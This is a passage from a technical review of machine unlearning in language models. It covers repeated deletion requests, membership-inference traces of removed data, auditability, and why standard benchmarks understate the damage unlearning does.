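Most of the experiments described so far unlearn one forget set from an intact model. A company that honours deletion requests has to unlearn again whenever new ones arrive, each time starting from a model that earlier updates have altered. Researchers call this sequential or continual unlearning. Experiments that test only one request can't detect damage that appears after later ones.

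The company also has less data to work with as requests accumulate. It may have had to erase the earlier forget sets, in which case it can't easily check whether a new update has restored something it removed before. *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* criticizes existing methods for ignoring such limits on access to earlier data. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) predicts that utility will become harder to preserve with each request, because the retain set keeps shrinking.

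### Three hundred requests in a row

In *FIT*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied much longer sequences of deletion requests than earlier work had. They had GPT-4o write 600 invented items, including personal profiles, imitation research papers and rumours. They trained each model on all 600 and then removed 300, one request at a time. In a preliminary trial with gradient ascent (GA), a single round of unlearning had little effect, but in a sequence of 100 requests the model began to collapse after about 25.

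For the main results they measured retained knowledge against a reference model trained only on the items to be kept:

$$\mathrm{R.U.}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\left|\frac{R}{R_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right|\right)$$

R combines the probability the model assigns to the right answers, the overlap between those answers and the model's own, and the accuracy of its next-token predictions. A model that matches the reference scores 1, and one that does half as well scores 0.5. Xu and colleagues score forgetting with the same formula, so a model that can no longer answer anything gets no credit for forgetting.

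| Model and method | R.U. after 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 | MMLU after 300 | GSM8K after 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| GA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.4% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2% | 47.1% |
| NPO | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 58.4% | 50.8% |
| NPO with KL | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| FIT | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |
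| Qwen3-14B, reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| GA | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 45.3% | 0% |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 72.1% | 57.9% |
| NPO with KL | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 76.5% | 73.1% |
| FIT | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 79.2% | 74.3% |

The build-up is clearest in the Qwen model. Under GA, it still scored 0.68 after 60 requests, but this fell to 0.27 after 120 and zero after 180. Llama had already collapsed by the first checkpoint. Under NPO, Llama declined more slowly, and the MMLU score again did not reflect most of the damage. It fell by less than eight points, while retained knowledge fell to 0.09.

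Damage doesn't always accumulate, however. With gradient difference, Llama's score was close to zero after 60 requests but recovered to 0.48 by the end, possibly because the retain training that accompanies each request repaired some of the earlier harm. Small changes in these scores mean little, because Xu and colleagues interpolated the intermediate references instead of training one for every checkpoint.

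### Why similar requests do more harm

Xu and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to overlap between requests. Requests to delete "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" have similar gradients. If *n* requests each contribute roughly the same gradient *g*, their sum is about *ng*, and it mostly affects the words the requests share. After enough requests, the model has trouble with "My name is". Xu and colleagues also blame unstable updates from applying the same method repeatedly, and gradual drift in parameters unrelated to the requests.

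Their method, FIT, has a step to address each cause. It first discards passages that closely resemble earlier requests, unless leaving a passage out noticeably changes the model's loss on the request. It then measures how sensitive that loss is to the input, and uses gentler unlearning methods for more sensitive requests. Finally, it blanks out each layer in turn to find which layers matter most to the request, and updates only the top quarter.

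Removing the choice of method lowered Llama's final retained score from 0.71 to 0.07 and its GSM8K score from 57% to 14%. Updating all layers lowered the retained score to 0.48, and removing the filter lowered it only to 0.63. So the overlap between requests seems to matter less than the choice of method. Switching between methods may not be essential, though, since NPO with KL still scored 0.60 when applied unchanged to all 300 requests.

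FIT used about half as much GPU memory as GA, but its filter compares new requests with a stored history of old ones. A company that has promised to erase the data may not be allowed to keep that history. The filter could also skip part of a valid request because that part resembles something the model has already unlearned.

An attacker could exploit the build-up by filing many deletion requests to make the model collapse, and Xu and colleagues include such an attacker in their threat model.

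### A four-request chain on news articles

In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tested a shorter sequence of requests. They made Llama-2-7B forget four batches of BBC articles from MUSE, applying each request to the model produced by the previous one. Their baseline was SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model being trained with the original model.

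They added a contrastive term to this, with weight λ. It pulls the model's activations on a forget passage towards those on a slightly altered copy of the same passage, and pushes them away from the activations on retain text. If the activations for the two kinds of text occupy separate regions, erasing the forget text should do less harm to the model's performance on retain text.

In the table, retained knowledge is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on news it should remember. The forgetting score, capped at 1, measures how far the model has moved from the original model towards the retrained reference.

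| After request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained knowledge, SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 |
| Retained knowledge, λ = 1 | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 |
| Retained knowledge, λ = 0.3 | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 |
| Forgetting, SimNPO | 0.556 | 0.807 | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| Forgetting, λ = 1 | 0.839 | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.604 |

A model unlearned with SimNPO lost 37% of the knowledge it was meant to keep between the first deletion request and the fourth. Most of that loss came in the last step, when its forgetting score also reached the maximum. With the contrastive term at full strength, the model lost only 3%, but it forgot less of the targeted material with each request. That also fails people whose articles are in the fourth batch, because the duty to delete them is as strong as it was for the first.

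Tang and Khanna combine the two scores in a harmonic mean. After one request, the mean is 0.56 with the contrastive term and 0.51 without it, a clear advantage for the new method. From the second request on, the two versions are nearly level, and they finish at 0.49 and 0.46. An ordinary single-request test would have shown the early advantage but not how it shrank. By this measure, over the whole chain of requests, the term mostly traded less complete deletion for better-preserved knowledge.

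The weaker setting, λ = 0.3, is more worrying. After two requests it looked much like SimNPO, but at the third it collapsed. When Tang and Khanna tested a single request on TOFU, this setting gave more coherent answers than λ = 1 and resisted relearning best of the values they tried. They now recommend λ = 1 for repeated requests. It's hard to say why a weak contrastive term should do worse than none, and chance may have played a part, since only one chain was reported per setting.

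The choice of retain data may matter as much as the objective. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) ran the four-request news test with a larger retain set than the original MUSE experiment had used for NPO. With the larger set, both NPO with KL and the paper's own method preserved utility well. Four requests therefore don't have to seriously damage a model, at least while the developer has plenty of text it's allowed to train on.

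### Updates that leave earlier deletions alone

A more direct approach is to stop each update from changing what earlier ones did. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, call their version continual orthogonal projection (COP). Let g_i be the gradient of the forget loss for an earlier request *i*. A small update Δθ changes that loss by about g_i · Δθ, so to first order the earlier deletion is undisturbed if

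$$g_i\cdot\Delta\theta=0\qquad\text{for every earlier request } i$$

The condition prevents the update from bringing back deleted material. It also prevents the update from continuing to unlearn material that the model has already forgotten, which would further reduce the model's utility.

Computing g_i requires the old forget set, which the company may no longer have. COP avoids this problem by working layer by layer. A linear layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔW x = 0 for every input that the old forget set produced at that layer, the layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same. This satisfies the condition and requires only a record of those inputs.

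After each request, COP therefore stores a compact set of perpendicular directions V that covers most of those inputs. Before each later update, it removes the part of the layer's gradient G that acts along them:

$$\tilde G=G\,(I-VV^{\top})$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and all the old forget text activated only the first. COP then sets the first column of the gradient to zero, so the new request can change only how the layer responds to the second input. COP does the same to the retain gradient, so retain training can't undo the old deletions, but it also can't repair harmless knowledge that depends on the same directions.

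Belieni and colleagues tested COP with five consecutive deletion requests. Each request covered two invented authors on TOFU or four real people on RWKU. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B. Overlap is the average overlap with the forgotten answers after the fifth request, so lower is better. All the methods include a retain term.

| Test and method | Utility after requests 1 and 5 | Same, with COP | Final overlap | Same, with COP |
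|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, original | 0.667 | – | 0.93 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.641, 0.224 | 0.641, 0.566 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.658, 0.456 | 0.614, 0.571 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| SimNPO | 0.613, 0.554 | 0.614, 0.600 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Refusal training | 0.634, 0.056 | 0.635, 0.477 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| RWKU, original | 0.497 | – | 0.72 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.569, 0.366 | 0.571, 0.485 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
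| NPO | 0.706, 0.603 | 0.689, 0.605 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SimNPO | 0.724, 0.620 | 0.726, 0.720 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Refusal training | 0.702, 0.559 | 0.702, 0.569 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The comparison is clearest with SimNPO, where both versions start at the same level and forget about equally, but COP keeps more utility on both tests. COP's largest gains are with gradient difference and with refusal training on TOFU, where it prevents a collapse. With gradient difference, COP also leaves more of the answers that were supposed to be forgotten, although the plain version's overlap with those answers is low partly because the model can hardly answer anything.

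The NPO rows are harder to interpret. COP has nothing to protect during the first request, so the gap in utility at that point (0.658 against 0.614 on TOFU) must come from different training settings. Belieni and colleagues tuned each version separately and tried at least three times as many configurations with COP, so COP had more chances to score well. They used one random seed. The RWKU utility score can rise above the original model's because it combines questions about world facts with questions from the retain set.

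Two earlier methods for continual unlearning did badly in these tests. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which encourages each request to change different parameters. Its utility on TOFU fell to 0.084 after two requests. But when Xu and colleagues ran the same method on Llama-3-8B, it still had a retained score of 0.62 after 300 requests. Because results vary this much, a developer can't rely on a published ranking and would have to test a long sequence of requests on its own model.

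### What the protection costs

COP adds two fairly small matrix multiplications to each update. After each request, it also makes one more pass over the forget set and compresses the inputs. It doesn't slow the finished model. For each layer, it stores one number per input for every protected direction. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* describes a related method that stores past gradients, and a single full gradient would take as many numbers as the layer has weights.

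The more serious problem is that each request can leave less room for later ones. In the main experiments, COP could protect up to 256 new directions per layer for each request. A layer with 3,072 inputs has only 3,072 independent directions, so if every request used its full allowance, none would be left after 12 requests, and the layer could no longer change. With a cap of 16, the same layer would last for 192 requests, but lower caps preserved less utility in the TOFU tests. Five requests are too few to show what happens as a layer runs out of directions.

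The protection is also weaker in practice than in theory. Belieni and colleagues prove that the model's output on a protected example never changes if the stored directions cover all its inputs and the projection applies to every parameter the training can alter. In their experiments, however, they dropped some directions to save space and left the word embeddings unprojected, so neither condition held.

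*Rotation Control Unlearning* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to small add-on matrices, training the changes for each request to be perpendicular to those for the previous request. The method needs no retain set, but it relies on a detector to set how strongly the changes apply to each prompt.

Developers can also make fewer updates. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that a company will collect requests and process them in periodic rounds, although this makes people wait longer for deletion. Its method uses refusal rules to avoid further weight changes.

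*A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate add-on for each deletion request, always starting from the original model rather than one altered by earlier requests, and then merges the add-ons. On 50 deletion tasks for a model that handles images and text, handling the requests in three different orders gave identical results, as expected when no request depends on the one before. But the company has to keep the original model, which still contains all the deleted material, for as long as requests keep coming.

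## Traces that reveal what was removed

Unlearning can expose the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a man asks a company to remove a record of his bankruptcy from its model, and someone with a list of names works out whose data the company removed. Even without seeing the record, they would learn that the training data mentioned the man and that he wanted the information gone.

Some failures described earlier make it easy to tell what was removed. The RMU model, for example, repeated the word "Answer" whenever a question named the Challenger, so its unlearning target was obvious to anyone who tried the name.

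Models that remain fluent after unlearning can leave subtler evidence of what was removed. Models usually predict text from their training data better than similar text they have never seen. *MUSE* uses this difference to test privacy by comparing the forget set with texts that the model never trained on. The result is an AUC, which in this test is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten text is harder for the model to predict than a randomly chosen unseen one. At 0.5, the two kinds of text are indistinguishable by this test. GA alone and NPO with ordinary retain training scored above 0.7 because they had made the forgotten texts unnaturally hard to predict. Versions with a KL term tended to stay well below 0.5, hardly better than the original model. A score far from 0.5 in either direction lets an outsider infer that the texts were in the training data, so stronger unlearning doesn't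 always improve privacy.

### Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, asked whether an outsider can tell that a model has undergone unlearning. They used RMU and NPO to remove WMDP's hazardous knowledge from four models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters. They gave the same prompts to the original and unlearned versions, and trained small classifiers to tell which version had produced each response, a task on which guessing would be right half the time. One classifier used the text of the answers, and another used the activations from which the model computes its next-token scores.

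On Zephyr-7B, the text classifier detected NPO with 99% to 100% accuracy, whether the prompts came from WMDP, MMLU or UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. This fits the other evidence that NPO changes a model's behaviour well beyond the target.

RMU left fainter traces in the text. On MMLU questions, Chen and colleagues detected it with 54% accuracy on Zephyr-7B, 77% on Qwen2.5-14B, 79% on Llama-3.1-8B and 96% on Yi-34B. One of these questions is about clustering algorithms, and both versions of Yi answer it correctly with a sensible explanation, so a human reader would have little evidence for telling them apart. The table shows how accuracy in detecting RMU from text depended on the prompts. "Mixed" classifiers were trained on equal parts WMDP and MMLU.

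| Model and classifier | WMDP prompts | MMLU prompts | UltraChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B, mixed | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixed | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |

A classifier trained only on answers about the hazardous topics did little better than guessing on anything else. The mixed classifiers did much better, but their training data included MMLU. UltraChat is therefore the stricter test of unrelated prompts, and their accuracy on it was eight to eleven percentage points lower than on MMLU.

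Using activations, Chen and colleagues detected RMU much more reliably, generally with over 90% accuracy, even on unrelated prompts. To find the source of the signal, they located the direction along which a layer's activations vary most and checked whether unlearning had shifted the activations along it. After NPO, the shift was visible in the last layer. After RMU, it was visible in the earlier layers whose weights RMU had changed, but not in the last layer. RMU's effect on unrelated prompts therefore starts in those earlier layers and may barely change the wording of the answer.

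Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The evidence is thin, because the four models come from different families and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored slightly below the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The trend depends mostly on the difference between Zephyr and Yi.

The access these tests require also limits the threat. A user of a commercial chatbot can collect its answers but normally can't see its activations. A tester also needs either examples from both versions of the model to train a classifier, or a classifier made for a different model. Chen and colleagues say their activation classifiers generalize well across models, but in their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the best classifier detected RMU 99.6% of the time and the other three between 75% and 82%.

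The classifier was trained to distinguish an original model from an unlearned one, which does not show that it can distinguish unlearning from an ordinary update. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that ordinary updates also change a model's internal states. Companies update their models often, so a tester without the right comparison could easily mistake an ordinary update for unlearning.

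Knowing that a company has unlearned something poses little threat to any one person, particularly if the company says openly that it honours deletion requests. It matters more when the target is hazardous knowledge, because an attacker can learn which models might be worth probing for what remains. The danger to individuals comes from someone learning which data the company removed. Chen and colleagues could also tell whether a given item belonged to the forget set with more than 70% accuracy.

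### Identifying the removed question

Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) studied this second problem in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*. They made 258 unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B, most of which were meant to forget a single question and answer from TOFU or RWKU. A tester then had to pick the question that the model had unlearned from a list, without seeing the true answer.

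The study covers four methods: gradient ascent (GA), gradient difference, GA with a KL term, and preference optimization. The main experiments all use gradient difference, which had worked best in early trials, so the headline accuracy of 99% applies to that method. The table gives the results for 101 models, each with five candidate questions drawn either from all topics or only from the topic of the forgotten question.

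| What the tester uses | Access needed | Correct, all topics | Correct, same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | None | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4's reading of the answers | Answers | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Loss, best version | Token probabilities | 22.7% | 20.7% |
| Size of the gradient | Weights | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the add-on matrices relative to the rest | Weights, with separate add-ons | 99.0% | 99.0% |

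Testers with access to a model's weights could almost always identify which question it had unlearned, while those without access did little better than chance. The gap widened with more candidates. Among 1,000 questions, the best weight-based test found the right one 98% of the time, while the loss-based test never did. On 30 models that had unlearned facts about public figures, Deepak and colleagues searched all 2,878 questions in the collection by first narrowing down the topic, and were right 90% of the time.

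The 99% figure is not realistic for a model behind an interface, and it may not be realistic for every open model either. The best test requires the small add-on matrices that Deepak and colleagues trained during unlearning, which a developer can merge into the main weights before release. Gradients outside the add-ons identified the right question only 33% of the time. Deepak and colleagues expect their results to extend to models unlearned by updating all their parameters, because the size of the add-on made no difference, but they did not test any such models. Their candidate lists also always contained the exact question used in the unlearning, whereas a real outsider would have to guess the wording.

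The near-chance results without the weights may not hold for more aggressive unlearning, because removing one answer and checking that the model still responds plausibly is about the gentlest form. Tiwary, Srivastava and A.P. (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods on Llama models that had to forget 10% of TOFU's authors, or 400 questions. Using only the text, they scored how abnormal each answer looked and tried to separate the answers to forgotten questions from the others. The AUC was at least 0.1 away from 0.5 for every method. It was 0.23 away for RMU and 0.37 away for gradient difference, so for gradient difference an outsider who learned whether forgotten answers score higher or lower would reach an AUC of 0.87.

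More thorough unlearning made detection easier in Deepak and colleagues' experiments too. When a model had to forget 20 related questions instead of one, the forgotten question's lead over the runner-up in score was about 20 times as large. Longer training also increased the lead. Deepak and colleagues suggest that teaching the model plausible alternative answers might hide the target better, since it would create uncertainty instead of a conspicuous gap. They didn't test this, and it could make the model invent answers on other subjects, as counterfactual tuning does.

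A trace may also point to the wrong person. In the experiment on Enron emails, unlearning some people's details suppressed almost everyone else's, so a tester who treated missing details as a sign of a deletion request would have wrongly suspected many people of making one.

### Comparing the old model with the new

Outsiders learn more when they can query both the original model and the unlearned one. In Deepak and colleagues' five-candidate test, the unlearned model's loss alone identified the right question 20% of the time, while the difference in loss between the two models identified it 49% of the time, without access to gradients. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that comparing the two models reveals more about the removed data than standard tests on the original model do. It also reports that, in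 an experiment with an image classifier, many retained examples became easier to identify as training data after the unlearning, even though the people behind them had not requested any deletion.

*Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that even exact retraining can leak the removed data if the earlier model stays available. The retrained reference is therefore a standard for the new model alone, and doesn't guarantee privacy across everything a company has released. A company that serves its model through an interface can switch off the old version when the new one arrives, but it can't recall copies of weights it has already published.

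### Evidence for an auditor

The person who asked for the deletion usually can't observe what the company did, so they have to take its word. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes three parties: the data owner who makes the request, the provider who carries it out, and an auditor who checks the result. An unlearning method that left no trace would be a drawback for the auditor, who couldn't distinguish it from doing nothing.

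Tiwary and colleagues propose to measure this kind of evidence directly. Let θ₀ be the original model and θ_u the unlearned one. For an answer *y* of |A| tokens to a question *x*, they compute

$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t}\Big[\log p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_{\theta_u}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

G is the average drop in the log-probability of the answer's tokens. If G is 2, each token has become about seven times less likely on average. A method's auditability is the AUC with which G separates the forget set from the retain set. A score of 1 means that every forgotten answer has a higher G than every retained one.

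By this measure, nine of the eleven methods scored 0.97 or more on an eight-billion-parameter Llama that had to forget 10% of the authors. The other two, GA and CEU, scored 0.62 and 0.80, probably because they had also destroyed most of the retained knowledge, so the probability of the retained answers fell too. Tiwary and colleagues attribute such failures to objectives that don't explicitly constrain the probability of the forgotten answers, but that can't be right for GA, which lowers exactly that probability. When the target was 5% of the authors, GA scored 0.70 because it had removed almost nothing.

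The provider's evidence and the outsider's clue are closely related, but computing G requires both models, while a member of the public sees only one model's answers. Tiwary and colleagues try to exploit this difference in two steps. First, they train the unlearned model further until G is at least 6 on the forget set and close to zero on the retain set. This makes the removal easier to audit but also easier for outsiders to notice. For GA, the distance of the outsider's AUC from chance rose from 0.10 to 0.30. In the second step, the original model drafts each answer, and a program rejects any draft on which the two models disagree too much and has the original model write another. With this filter, the outsider's AUC was between 0.11 and 0.15 from chance for every method. That is a large improvement for gradient difference but none for GA, which had started at 0.10.

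This solution leaves much of a deletion request unmet, because the original model, which still contains the data, continues to answer users. The unlearned model is used only as a filter to detect forbidden answers, so the audit certifies a model whose output users never see. The filter also rejects harmless answers when the forgotten and retained texts resemble each other. On MUSE's news articles, it lowered the average retention score from 0.57 to 0.38.

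The required gap is also hard to justify by the retraining standard. A G of 6 means that each token of the answer is, on average, about 400 times less likely than before. A retrained model would still predict the ordinary words in the answer, so its gap would probably be much smaller. An audit that rewards large gaps could push developers towards the over-forgetting that MUSE's privacy test penalizes.

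A large gap is good evidence that the provider changed how the model treats the requested data, but much weaker evidence that the data are gone. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* reports that outputs can pass several tests for unlearning while the computation behind the original knowledge stays intact. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) finds that a weak membership test can wrongly suggest success, and *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stricter test could still detect unlearned texts.

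Confidential access is a more practical way to serve both interests. An auditor bound to secrecy could examine both models and the provider's records, while the public could query only the new model. This isn't possible with open-weight models. Tiwary and colleagues deliberately create the gap, and they warn that anyone who obtained the weights could use it to recover the data that someone asked to delete.

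## Why published evaluations understate the costs

Researchers found most of the damage described so far with tests built to look for it. Papers that propose an unlearning method usually report results on a few standard benchmarks instead. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2025) surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% judged success by one set of questions about what the model should forget and another about what it should retain. TOFU and WMDP alone featured in 31% of the papers, so a weakness in these two benchmarks affects many published results.

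### Retention tested on the training questions

If a retention test reuses questions from the retain set, a model can pass by memorizing the answers. Peleg and colleagues showed how misleading such a test can be, using the models they had trained on LKF-style questions about the Challenger disaster. LKF's test repeats the retain questions from training, while SUITE's uses new questions about the same related topics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

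| Method | Questions used in training | New questions, same topics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 24.0 |
| GradDiff | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| JensUn | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 32.0 |

By LKF's test, NPO almost tripled the model's knowledge of related topics. On new questions, it had lost more than two fifths of that knowledge. (The original model's two scores differ because the questions do, so each result should be compared with the original in its own column.)

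NPO, PDU and GradDiff all trained the model on the correct answers to the retain questions. The other three methods only kept its predictions or activations close to the original model's, so they gave it little chance to memorize answers it hadn't known. Their scores in the two columns are similar. LKF's test therefore favours the methods that do the most damage.

TOFU has a similar weakness. As Thaker and colleagues point out, it tests models on the questions used in training and on rewordings of them. Only its questions about real authors and general facts are new to the model.

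The problem is also common in benchmarks for models that process images. Of the eight that Chew and colleagues reviewed, five test on the same data used for unlearning, and the other three only partly separate the test data from the unlearning data. This overlap may not matter when the target is an exact string such as a password. But a landmark can appear in many different photographs, and Chew and colleagues found a much larger gap between training and test results when the target appeared in a picture than in text.

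### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Standard benchmarks test forgotten and retained material separately, but real questions often involve both. The 2026 survey *Unlearning in LLMs* gives the example of a question about Botox as a treatment for migraine, which is ordinary medicine but involves a toxin that someone could misuse as a weapon.

Thaker and colleagues altered the TOFU benchmark by pairing a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author in the same prompt. A retrained model invented an answer to the first and answered the second correctly, which is how an unlearned model should behave. A model trained to refuse questions about the forgotten authors replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden prompts and then corrupts them, also tended to treat the whole prompt as forbidden. Both did well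 on questions about retained authors asked separately, but far worse on the pairs. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both cases, but its score on separate questions was already lower.

An altered version of the MMLU test, later used by Dang and colleagues, replaces one wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2". It omits questions containing "not" or "except", where the virus might have been a correct answer. This substitution lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU by 28 percentage points overall and by nearly 30 in college biology, while the original model generally improved slightly. A version of RMU with extra training to make the forgetting more robust did worse than guessing in every category tested.

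Dang and colleagues found a drop of only 9.5 points for RMU on the same base model. Both teams found damage that ordinary MMLU misses, but the size of the damage probably depends on how each RMU model was trained.

A test whose questions all take the same form also rewards shortcuts. Thaker and colleagues wrote a simple filter for TOFU that withholds the answer whenever a forgotten author's full name appears in the question or the reply. It blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of the others, so by TOFU's measure it has no side effects. In real use, a filter that protected one John Smith would also block questions about every other John Smith. TOFU can't detect this problem because its invented authors don't share names with anyone else in the test.

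Newer benchmarks address some of these faults. *Unlearning in LLMs* describes one called BLUR (not the method of the same name), which combines forget and retain questions and inserts forget terms into harmless questions. Existing methods often do much worse on it than on earlier benchmarks, and simple baselines sometimes beat more elaborate methods.

### Damage that multiple-choice scores hide

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* lists MMLU, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag and ARC as the usual tests of utility, and takes stable scores as a sign that the model has kept its abilities. Researchers usually run these as multiple-choice tests, and a model can often pick the right option even when it can no longer write the answer.

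Chew and colleagues tested retained knowledge with questions in three formats. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on new text questions about real people, landmarks and other things it was supposed to retain.

| Method | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0 | 65.8 | 68.8 |
| NPO | 77.9 | 51.1 | 23.5 |
| LLMU | 77.1 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| RMU | 75.9 | 58.0 | 54.9 |
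| Gradient ascent | 66.4 | 44.9 | 19.5 |
| Gradient difference | 69.3 | 87.5 | 81.5 |

NPO lowered the multiple-choice score by about two points but cut the free-text score by two thirds. Free-text accuracy fell just as much on the material the model was meant to forget, so the damage was indiscriminate. Similarly, LLMU lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's multiple-choice accuracy by about one point but cut its free-text score from 59 to 27.

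Gradient difference shows the opposite pattern. Its multiple-choice score fell while its other two scores rose, possibly because training on the retain set taught the model how the expected answers were worded. Multiple choice can therefore also overstate damage, so a fair test needs more than one format.

General tests also miss losses close to the target, and sometimes losses far from it. Peleg and colleagues made Ministral-3-3B forget SUITE's four topics one after another. With the unlearning method PDU, MMLU rose from 65.3% to 67.0%, while accuracy on the knowledge most closely related to the target fell from 38.7% to 18.7%. With GradDiff, another method, MMLU was 65.6%, but accuracy fell from 58.8% to 38.6% even on the most distant topics.

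Recent surveys only partly recognize the problem. Xu, Du and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning* (2026), call most existing metrics "relatively superficial", but their criticism is that the metrics provide little evidence of whether forgetting withstands an attack. *Unlearning in LLMs* warns that results look too good when forget and retain material are kept separate, but it ranks methods by their utility on TOFU, a benchmark that separates them.

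### A measure of damage near the boundary

*Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) proposes a direct measure of the damage unlearning does to retained data similar to the forgotten data. The paper studies classifiers that must forget a whole category of images. Many methods preserved average accuracy on the remaining categories but harmed the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones more than other retained images.

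Their measure doesn't need any retained images. It takes images from the forgotten category and alters each by a small amount, at most ε, typically so that the original classifier no longer assigns it to that category. It then computes

$$\mathrm{OU@}\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[D\big(\tilde p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x')\ \big\|\ p_{\theta_u}(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

Here x′ is an altered image, and p_θu gives the unlearned model's probabilities for each category. p̃_θ gives the original model's probabilities after removing the forgotten category and rescaling the rest, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose the original model gives an altered image probabilities of 50% cat, 40% dog and 10% fox, and cats are the forgotten category. The unlearned model should give 80% dog and 20% fox. If it gives 20% dog and 80% fox, it has lost information about dogs and foxes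 that it didn't need to lose to forget cats.

All of the evidence comes from image classifiers, including one for faces, so it can't show how much unlearning damages language models. The measure would also be hard to apply to them. Deleting a category from a classifier's short list is simple, but a language model can express a forgotten fact in many ways, and many of the words involved have harmless uses. Testing most heavily near the target does carry over, and RippleBench and the closest questions in SUITE already do this with text.

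### Forget sets that don't match what the model knows

TOFU's forget set contains exactly the facts that researchers trained into the model. Someone who asks a company to delete their data can't see what the company's model has learned, so the request will probably omit some of those facts and include others the model never learned.

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch in *Confess What You Know* (2026). They chose 20 of TOFU's authors as targets and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten facts about each, along with everything about the other 180. They then compared gradient ascent on five of the ten known facts about each target author with gradient ascent on the same five plus five that the model had never seen. The table shows the probability the model gave to correct answers before unlearning and after 60 steps.

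| Questions about | Before | Known facts only | Never-learned facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Retained authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

The two versions forgot about equally well, but the one with never-learned facts did much more damage to retained knowledge. To explain this, Kim and colleagues split the effect of one update on the retain loss into two parts:

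$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_R\approx\eta\left(\frac{n_K}{n}\,g_K\cdot g_R+\frac{n_N}{n}\,g_N\cdot g_R\right)$$

The unlearning request contains both facts the model has learned and facts it never learned. Throughout unlearning, the loss gradient on the never-learned facts overlapped with the gradient on the retained facts far more than the gradient on the learned facts did. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which helps explain why never-learned facts are so disruptive. Many tokens in an unfamiliar answer get nearly the full push from the start, even though the model has no knowledge of that answer to remove.

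The damage looks smaller in the model's actual answers. On questions about retained authors, their overlap with the correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.64 in the first version and 0.61 in the second. Kim and colleagues didn't run a version with five extra facts that the model knew, so some of the difference may come from the larger request.

They then compared three ways of building a forget set without access to the training data:

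| Forget set | Facts the model was never taught | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers recalled freely by a language model | 91% | 3.53 |
| Text produced by RWKU's procedure | 68% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.11 |

CONFS, the paper's own method, prompts the model for facts about a person, follows up on details, and keeps only the answers the model gives consistently. Even so, more than half of the resulting facts were not among those the model had been taught.

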